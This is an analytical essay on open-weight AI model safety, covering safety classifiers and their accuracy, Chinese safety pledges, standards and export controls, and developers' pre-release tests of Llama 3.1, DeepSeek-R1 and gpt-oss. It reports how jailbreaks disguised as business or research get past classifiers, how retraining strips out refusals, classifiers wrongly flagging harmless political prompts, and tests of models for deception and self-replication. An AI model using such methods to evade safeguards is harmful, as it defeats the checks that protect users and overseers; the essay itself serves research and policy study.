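A classifier's categories show what its developer wanted to stop. The original Llama Guard has six, covering violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists four for ShieldGemma: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. NVIDIA's and Alibaba's 2025 lists are longer.

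| | Llama Guard (2023) | Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (2025) | Qwen3Guard (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 6 | 23 | 9 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named under "Guns & Illegal Weapons" | No separate category; "Guns and Illegal Weapons" | No separate category; weapons in general come under "Violent" |
| Hacking | Not named | "Malware" | Named under "Non-violent Illegal Acts" |
| Political content | None | "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" | "Politically Sensitive Topics" |
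| Copyright | None | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese classifier is therefore not the only one with a political category. Alibaba also defines its category narrowly, as the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about governments, history or public figures that could deceive the public. In use, the category seems to cover more than this. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested classifiers for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom on 665 prompts in the language of Taiwanese internet users, 20 percent of them unsafe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine.

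Llama Guard 3, by contrast, wrongly flagged only 14 safe prompts but missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones. Many of those it missed used local slang or phrased an insult as a question. Chu and her colleagues judged safety by Taiwanese standards, so the test measures how well each classifier fits Taiwan. The results still suggest that anyone who downloads Alibaba's classifier and turns on strict mode gets some of the political caution of its home market.

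All three lists treat biological weapons as a small part of a larger category, although safety frameworks treat them as one of the gravest risks. Llama Guard names them, but its whole weapons category had only 166 labelled prompts, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning. In Meta's test, it caught 94 percent of the prompts in the weapons category, but 39 percent of its flags there were wrong. A classifier trained this way may well recognise a crude request for a bomb, but it is much less certain to recognise a biologist's technical question as one step in making a weapon. The usual tests of hate speech and insults do not measure this ability.

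### The closed developers' classifiers

Researchers can compare the open classifiers with the moderation services that closed developers offer their customers. In 2023 OpenAI's service had eleven categories, all variants of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and Microsoft's had four. Neither had a category for weapons or drugs. On Meta's test prompts, OpenAI's service caught 25 percent of the unsafe ones at a threshold of 0.5, while Llama Guard caught 86 percent. This is weak evidence about which classifier was better, because Meta had labelled the prompts by its own rules. The two performed almost equally on OpenAI's own test.

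More recent comparisons test open classifiers alongside hosted services whose weights are not public. *Poly-Guard* (2025) covers open classifiers from Meta, Google, IBM and NVIDIA and hosted services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Hosted filters can be unreliable too. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the filters built into AI platforms vary widely in how well they work.

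These comparisons cover services that customers can buy, not the filters that Anthropic or OpenAI runs in front of its own chatbot, so they cannot show whether an open developer's classifier is as accurate as those filters. Anthropic's framework can make stronger safeguards a condition of deployment, but nothing comparable requires someone who downloads Llama Guard to use it, however dangerous the model they run it with.

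### How well the open classifiers work

Most comparisons of open classifiers come from companies that make one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is an exception. Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten open classifiers from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute on 1,445 prompts, including ordinary conversations, plainly harmful requests and many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards).

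Accuracy ranged from 38.0 to 85.3 percent. Qwen3Guard scored highest, followed by WildGuard at 82.8 percent and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0 percent. The Llama Guard models let through almost all the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of the harmful ones.

Young wrote 145 of the prompts for the study. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0 percent of the prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. Every classifier did worse on the new prompts, though Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that developers had trained their classifiers on the public tests, so that high scores partly reflect memorization. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research. In either case, an attacker who writes a new prompt is more likely to get past a classifier than the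 published scores suggest.

Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because the new set is small and the rows in Young's table of sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total. Llama Guard's very low scores also conflict with Alibaba's tests, where Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 79.4 on English prompts. The many jailbreaks in Young's set may explain much of that gap.

Two classifiers, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes answered the harmful request instead of judging it. Inan and colleagues had warned in 2023 that this could happen, because a classifier built from a language model can still generate text like any other language model.

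Later tests by companies with a stake in the results give a better idea of how often the classifiers flag harmless content. In November 2026 *Exstill* (2026), which presents a rival family of classifiers, compared six models on 72,229 texts in six languages. gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of harmless content, while the larger of the paper's own classifiers flagged 9.8 percent. In the Taiwanese test, gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest rate, flagging 7.0 percent of safe prompts, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 3.9 percent. The rates depend heavily on the texts, but even the lower ones would annoy users of a busy service.

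### Did this practice spread best?

Meta, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Mistral have all released open safety classifiers. Among the leading Chinese developers, Alibaba has released one, but the comparisons by Young, Artificial Analysis, and Calvi and colleagues include none from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot or MiniMax.

By the end of 2025, five of these ten companies had released a classifier and four had published a safety framework, with Alibaba accounting for the difference. Mistral's release of a classifier in 2026 widened the gap. Classifiers have spread somewhat further than frameworks did over the same period and reached China earlier, but looking only at Alibaba leaves out half of what happened there.

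Releasing a safety classifier is a small burden for a developer. Meta trained Llama Guard on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A classifier also makes a company's main models more attractive to business customers, who need some kind of filter. Most importantly for an open developer, releasing a classifier never requires it to delay or withhold another model, as a safety framework might. These incentives probably explain more of the practice's spread than any pledge does, since the companies without frameworks also released classifiers.

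But publishing a classifier is only the second level of uptake, and the protection depends on whether someone runs it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral as part of an effort to add guardrails from the outside. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company offers no hosted version, so developers have to run the classifier themselves.

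### How many hosts run one?

Hosts have practical reasons not to run safety classifiers. A classifier adds cost and delay to every request, and a service that checks answers may have to hold text back before showing it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current classifiers need a graphics processor to work at a usable speed and take seconds on an ordinary processor. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, found that developers often struggle to find a classifier with the behaviour and speed they need.

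The best available evidence on hosts comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. It scanned for publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a program for operating AI models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days it found 175,000 in 130 countries, with a core of 23,000 generating most of the activity. Nearly half of the computers had models that could use tools to run code or contact other systems. The Hacker News (2026) reported that slightly more than 30 percent of the computers were in China.

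SentinelLABS describes these machines as operating outside the guardrails and monitoring that commercial platforms apply by default, but it did not count how many of their owners had added a classifier. The share could be small, since someone who leaves a model open to the internet is unlikely to have configured it carefully, but that is a guess. The scan also provides little information about companies that run open models privately, behind their own applications, and these may filter far more often because they have customers and reputations to protect. A useful count would have to sample both groups, for instance by sending each service a few prompts that any common classifier would block.

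A developer can get some benefit from a classifier without relying on hosts to run it. Alibaba used Qwen3Guard during training to score a model's answers and reward the safer ones, and found that the model became substantially safer while remaining about as helpful. The safer behavior stays with the weights, at least until someone retrains the model to remove it.

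## December 2024 to 2026: China's commitments, standards and state testing

Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024, nine months before it released Qwen3Guard, it signed a similar Chinese pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. DeepSeek, Tencent and 14 other Chinese companies also signed. An industry consortium, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments. The ministry also guides the consortium, so the pledge carried more official weight than its voluntary form suggests.

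### A pledge without red lines

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the new text with the Seoul commitments. Of the 17 companies, only Zhipu (now Z.ai) had already signed in Seoul. Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese pledge, because many of the duties were similar and some of the wording was identical. No law prescribed that wording, so the overlap is fairly good evidence of borrowing.

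| Duty | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe risks | Red-teaming for severe risks |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | None |
| Response | Say what happens at the threshold; in the extreme case, do not develop or deploy | None tied to a threshold |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how it works in practice | Be open with government and the public about models' risks, abilities and limits |
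| Organisation | Assign responsibility inside the company | Set up internal structures for safety |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights | More detailed duties on data and critical infrastructure |
| Open release | No special rule | Take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Research and benefits | Study the risks; apply models to global problems | Much the same |

The Chinese text improves on the Seoul commitments by mentioning open-source projects, but it lacks the two duties that could change a release. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, disclose the finding and still publish the weights. Only the line about "appropriate" measures would restrict it, and without a threshold, an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken that line.

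Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy grow and was wary of looking restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Singer infers this from government policy, since no signatory explained the omission. Singer also points out that the alliance's pledges can foreshadow law. Recommendations its working groups made in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

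Dangerous capabilities had not followed that path by early 2026. According to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, cited in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, Chinese regulation of the most advanced models does not require regular red-teaming. The interview is also cited as saying that regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on researchers reporting problems to the government in time.

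### Did DeepSeek drop out?

China's AI Safety and Development Association restated the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The association is a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The restated commitments put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing the most serious risks. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round.

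A reader commenting under the article calls this highly misleading. The reader says the July document was the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet been asked to sign. The reader also says that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first set of promises, and links to a CAICT web page. If the comment is right, DeepSeek's absence means nothing, and by reporting on itself DeepSeek had gone further than most signatories of either pledge. An unsigned comment is weak evidence, but anyone who reads Chinese can check its specific explanation. Until someone does, the missing signature is a poor basis for concluding that DeepSeek had changed its mind.

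Elmgren and his colleagues report that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025. This claim is better supported, and it is consistent with METR's list.

### What a public AI service must pass

While the pledges stayed general, China's standards for public AI services became very specific. The main one is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but officials use it to support the registration of services that could influence public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

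Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard's title begins, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, or spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets
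- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

A company must first prepare at least 2,000 questions that might draw out one of the 31 risks, 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and refresh them every month. An assessor then takes samples and applies the following pass marks.

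| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
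| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions the model should answer must cover topics including China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes.

The 90 percent mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can reach it while failing every question about one of them. Suppose a company's question bank has 2,000 items, 50 of them about promoting terrorism, the minimum for that category. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these. A model that gave unsafe answers to all the terrorism questions and safe answers to everything else would score about 97.5 percent.

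The list also omits most of what a Western safety framework covers. The 31 risks don't explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. An assessor could perhaps count instructions for making a pathogen as a danger to national security or as content forbidden by another law. But the test measures whether an answer is unacceptable to publish, not how much it would help a competent person carry out an attack, so a dry, accurate paragraph of microbiology might pass.

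### Do these rules reach downloaded weights?

The standard applies to organisations that offer generated content to the public, for instance through a chatbot or a programming interface. It sets no test or condition for publishing a model's weights. The most relevant section covers models that run on a user's own device, and requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, install a keyword filter and send security updates when the device is online. These duties suit a phone maker with a built-in assistant, but DeepSeek cannot send updates to someone who has copied its weights onto a private server.

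The rules still affect downloaded models in two ways. A company in China that builds a public service on a downloaded open model becomes a provider itself and has to meet the standard, while a company in Brazil using the same file does not. The standard also applies its 90 percent mark to the model's output before any filtering, so developers have to train acceptable behaviour into the model itself, and downloaded copies start out with it. This helps explain the political caution that users outside China sometimes notice in downloaded Chinese models.

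Much of the rest of the standard covers service-level safeguards, including checking what users type, having staff monitor the service and suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal material. It is unclear how strictly the standard is enforced in China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation in May 2026, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

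### A Chinese framework with red lines

In July 2025, seven months after the December pledge, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework set out red lines for AI in China. It was published by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, rather than by a company. The two later revised it as version 2.0.

The first version sets two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it means suspending development, deployment or both. To decide where a model falls, an assessor considers the setting where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities could enable that harm. The Western frameworks use the same if-then structure, and the red line serves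 the same purpose as the duty to halt in the Seoul commitments.

Alongside the framework, the two organisations published test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biology and chemistry, and called for more detailed study. The results are for models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those Chinese companies release now.

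Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw Chinese evaluators moving closer to British and American ones in both the risks they test for and the methods they use. Before this, Chinese evaluators had done little work on strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction.

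Open developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do not have to adopt the framework, though, and a laboratory that finds another organisation's model over the yellow line cannot delay the model's release. By the end of 2025, the framework's main effect was to give Chinese developers a domestic template for a safety policy, which removed one excuse for not having one.

### CAICT's ratings

CAICT, which announced the December pledge, also tests models. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the industry alliance to recruit companies to take part. In July 2025 it published ratings for 15 models from three open developers: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports the range of the ratings.

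| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

These tests assessed the security of models as programming tools, so "high" has a different meaning here than in Meta's framework, where it refers to helping someone cause a catastrophe. Still, a state-linked institute with strong reason to want Chinese AI to look good rated 11 of the 15 models medium or worse.

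However, CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, which makes them much less useful. Only four models did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. A business choosing between Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek needs more detail than that, as does a researcher who wants to repeat the tests. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also spares them the public embarrassment that might push them to fix a model.

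Other findings in a CAICT report of November 2025 have the same problem. An unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at three times its earlier rate when testers used prompts designed to provoke it. The report doesn't give the earlier rate, so the increase could be from one harmful answer in a thousand to three, or from one in ten to three. The report is more informative when it names a model. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive material in 6 percent of its reasoning, which the model writes out before its answer. A filter that checked only the final answers would miss this material.

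CAICT invited companies to register models and products for testing in June and July 2026, after which it planned to issue certificates and publish results. The programme has five parts. The tests Ding highlights include automated tests of AI agents and tests of coding models, AI smartphones and the share of coding work that an AI can do on its own. None of them measures how much a model could help with biological weapons. The certificates give companies a commercial reason to take part, but a company with a weak model can stay away.

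### Official guidance on open weights

The Chinese government supported open models for years before its guidance first discussed their dangers, in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 released this version on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to the framework.

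*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The discussion warns that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models of their own. The proposed remedy is only to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which addresses the first risk but not the second.

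To keep extremists from learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the framework also proposes leaving sensitive material in those fields out of the training data. This measure is more useful for open models because its effect remains when others download the weights. For loss of control, the framework suggests "circuit breakers" and a single emergency switch, which are useless once other people hold copies.

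The framework has no legal force, but earlier guidance like it quickly turned into standards. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and had drafted a plan for the matching technical standards four months later. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as a deliberate strategy in which the regulator, after its early rules on generative AI, stopped rushing out binding law and kept its influence by updating the framework every year.

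Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's regular briefing, *AI Safety in China*. Neither risk is named in the content standard's 31 categories.

### Sorting models into tiers

Chinese legal scholars have meanwhile proposed something stricter than guidance. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there:

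1. Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file paperwork with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
3. Developers would in principle not open core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The list would work much like the "do not release" level in Meta's original framework, except that the state would decide which models it covers.

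Cheung and Wang overstate their evidence when they write that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance. They concede in their conclusion that the idea is still only being discussed among scholars and in party media. Their firmest evidence is a July 2026 Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

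Cheung and Wang also give concrete reasons for openness. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of the American total. Open release lets developers everywhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to them. It also lets the Chinese government and military run models offline on classified data, without a supplier who could cut them off. An engineer at Zhipu argued to Cheung and Wang that publishing the biggest models changes little for China's security, because few people can afford to run them at scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument is fairly strong for a rival state but weaker for a criminal group, which may need only one copy and some rented hardware.

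### The export-control proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI items included model weights. The ministries took comments until 15 November but required exporters to register certain transfers from the first day.

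According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, or of AI agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or central government work. Companies could export "important" large models under restrictions. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the restrictions target the strongest models, which would include those that open developers most want to publish.

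Suppose a Chinese company has finished a new model in the restricted group. The controls do not apply if foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the technology stays in China. Putting the weights on Hugging Face would make the technology itself available to anyone abroad, so the company would have to go through the authorities first, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. Once the weights are public, they fall outside the controls.

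If the final rules keep this design, China will have a checkpoint at the last moment when it can still stop an open model, which neither the December pledge nor the content standard provides. The ministry wants to keep valuable technology from leaking to competitors and to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Any strong programming model can do some of both, so these items would limit dangerous capabilities if officials read them broadly, but a narrow reading would cover only specialised hacking tools.

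The first registrations came within six days of the proposal. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. Officials may have begun work with the companies earlier, but a procedure this fast is unlikely to include much testing of what harm a model could do if misused.

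### Is Beijing preparing to close its models?

The argument that China is preparing limits on open weights begins with the sequence of events. Guidance named the risks of open weights in 2025, scholars proposed tiers in the spring of 2026, the commerce ministry met the companies by July, and a draft rule followed in October. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

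The case for continued openness relies on what officials have allowed. They let Moonshot publish the full weights of Kimi K3 in July, weeks after the reported meetings on limits. The October draft exempts everything already released and eases licensing for open-source exports. President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in July, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) repeated the commitment to openness when the draft came out. Concordia AI said in its briefing on the controls that they were not the end of open weights.

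Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security and control. In his speech, Xi raised security and control directly after openness, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would trigger a ban, since the state watches domestic platforms closely whatever model a dissident uses. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model, or a demonstration that one could help design a pathogen, seems more likely to trigger one. Even then, officials might first require filtered training data or stronger refusals before prohibiting publication. They may also feel they have time, because Chinese models trail American ones and the worst surprises should therefore happen in America first.

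Webster's reading fits the evidence best. The October draft lets officials refuse a release without committing them to refuse any, which would suit a government that is still undecided. The two quick registrations suggest that officials favour openness for now, but both were approvals. The first delay or refusal, and the reason officials give for it, will be far more informative.

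## 2024 and 2025: developers test models that anyone will be able to download

China's proposed export controls and a company's own safety framework can stop a dangerous release only if somebody tests the model first. Meta tested its open models for dangerous capabilities before it had a framework. In July 2024, two months after signing the Seoul commitments, it released Llama 3.1 and reported trials measuring how much the model helped people plan or carry out attacks.

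### Llama 3.1 against the open web

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 made people better at hacking than they were with internet access alone. Novices and experienced attackers first attempted a simulated hacking challenge using the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and the largest version of the model, which has 405 billion parameters. Any improvement on the second challenge would be an estimate of the model's "uplift", or how much it had helped.

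*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's separate paper on hacking tests, reports that Llama 3.1 did not significantly raise the success rate. This is somewhat more convincing because participants had already practised once before they got the model, which should have made it look more helpful than it was. But a trial like this can miss a real effect if it is small or if participants don't know how to use a model well.

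Meta designed another trial to find out whether Llama 3.1 could meaningfully help people plan a chemical or biological attack. In a separate test with no human participants, Meta gave two of the models control of computers with hacking tools. The models attempted the stages of a ransomware attack on a Windows server, from scouting the network to acting on the server after a break-in. Meta published the test's code, so other developers could run it on their own models.

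Meta did not find that the model significantly helped hackers, but it still advised cloud companies hosting the model to also run Llama Guard 3, which can log and block requests for help with cyberattacks.

Meta's hacking trial compared people who had the model with people who had only the open web. This baseline is strict because any help beyond what a search engine offers counts against the model, even if other models already offer it. OpenAI chose more lenient baselines when it tested its own open models a year later.

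### What DeepSeek added to its paper

In December 2024, DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge to red-team its models for severe risks. It released its reasoning model R1 a month later. The first version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had sections on training, performance and failed experiments, but none on safety.

The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature on 17 September. By then people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues now acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that users could damage its safety protections by training it further. They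 added a long safety report as supplementary material.

The report covers R1 both on its own, as someone who downloads it would run it, and behind the filter that DeepSeek uses on its service. The filter compares what the user typed with a list of keywords. If there is a match, the service sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3's assessment determines whether the service retracts the answer. DeepSeek published this prompt and recommended that other companies offering R1 build a similar system. V3 is also an open-weight model, so these companies could copy most of the design.

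For the main test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, then translated them into English for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. In a sample, its labels matched those of human reviewers more than 95 percent of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232. In the table, the figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filters those companies run.

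| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

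With its filter, R1 looks as safe as the best closed models, mainly because the service refuses so much. Without it, R1 gave an unsafe answer to about six in seven jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that the model's inherent safety was moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and for a separate test in 50 languages, where R1 alone scored 74.2 percent and GPT-4o 75.2, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 alone gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The missing filter can't fully explain R1's jailbreak results, because V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base, did far better without one.

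DeepSeek also wrote that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well", but this too depends on the filter. R1's answers to these questions were unsafe 6.6 percent of the time with the filter and 28.9 percent of the time without it. The unfiltered rate was worse than R1's average across all topics.

On six public safety benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0 percent with its filter and 85.9 percent without it, compared with 94.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's two averages differ only because of HarmBench, the one benchmark for which DeepSeek gave a separate unfiltered score. R1 scored 89.3 percent on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0 percent without it. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak results on this benchmark to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so the low score exaggerates the danger.

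These tests all measure whether R1 will answer a harmful question, not how much the answer would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a network. Unlike Meta, DeepSeek did not compare people working with and without the model. It also did not report testing a retrained version, though it had named retraining as a danger. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a Springer Nature website, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it is all static, whereas real attackers look for new methods. The jailbreak collection only partly answers this objection, because it is also a fixed list.

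### Did the reviewers cause it?

Peer review probably led DeepSeek, at least in part, to publish details about the model's safety. Scientific American, in an article by a Nature reporter, states that DeepSeek added them in response to reviewers' comments. The dates are consistent with this, since DeepSeek took most of the public benchmark scores from an independent evaluation site as it stood in April 2025, three months after the release. The December pledge had also called for openness about models' risks, but if it had been enough to prompt a safety section, one would more likely have appeared in January.

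The same timing limits peer review, because the weights were already public and those benchmark scores cannot have influenced the release. Peer review also depends on a company wanting a journal publication enough to accept the reviewers' demands, and R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through the process. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, called it a welcome precedent because a system's risks are hard to judge if developers don't share much of how they built it. Peer review did lead DeepSeek to publish a damaging number about its own model, which few pledges have achieved.

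### OpenAI trains a harmful version of its own model

When OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss in 2025, it already had a safety framework for its closed models, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's main threshold, "High", in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had just treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but that was a closed product, so OpenAI could rely on safeguards in the service itself, which it could not do with gpt-oss.

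In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model for additional safety tests (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe tests that OpenAI ran before deciding to publish the weights. They write that developers of open models, including Meta with Llama 3 and Google with Gemma, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. This is unfair to Meta, which had also run its trials with people, but it accurately describes DeepSeek's later report. A refusal rate applies only to the model as released, and a determined attacker will modify the model.

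OpenAI therefore tried to produce the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that it could. Its researchers trained one version to stop refusing, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI stated its assumptions and chose an attacker far more capable than the novice in its threshold. If that attacker could not raise gpt-oss to High, a novice presumably could not either.

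The researchers used a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model and did not release the harmful versions they made from it. They skipped the framework's third risk category, AI that improves itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and that a little extra training would not change this.

Attackers behave roughly as OpenAI assumed, at least in the first step, which is to remove the model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that other people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without the refusals since its release.

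### The biology results

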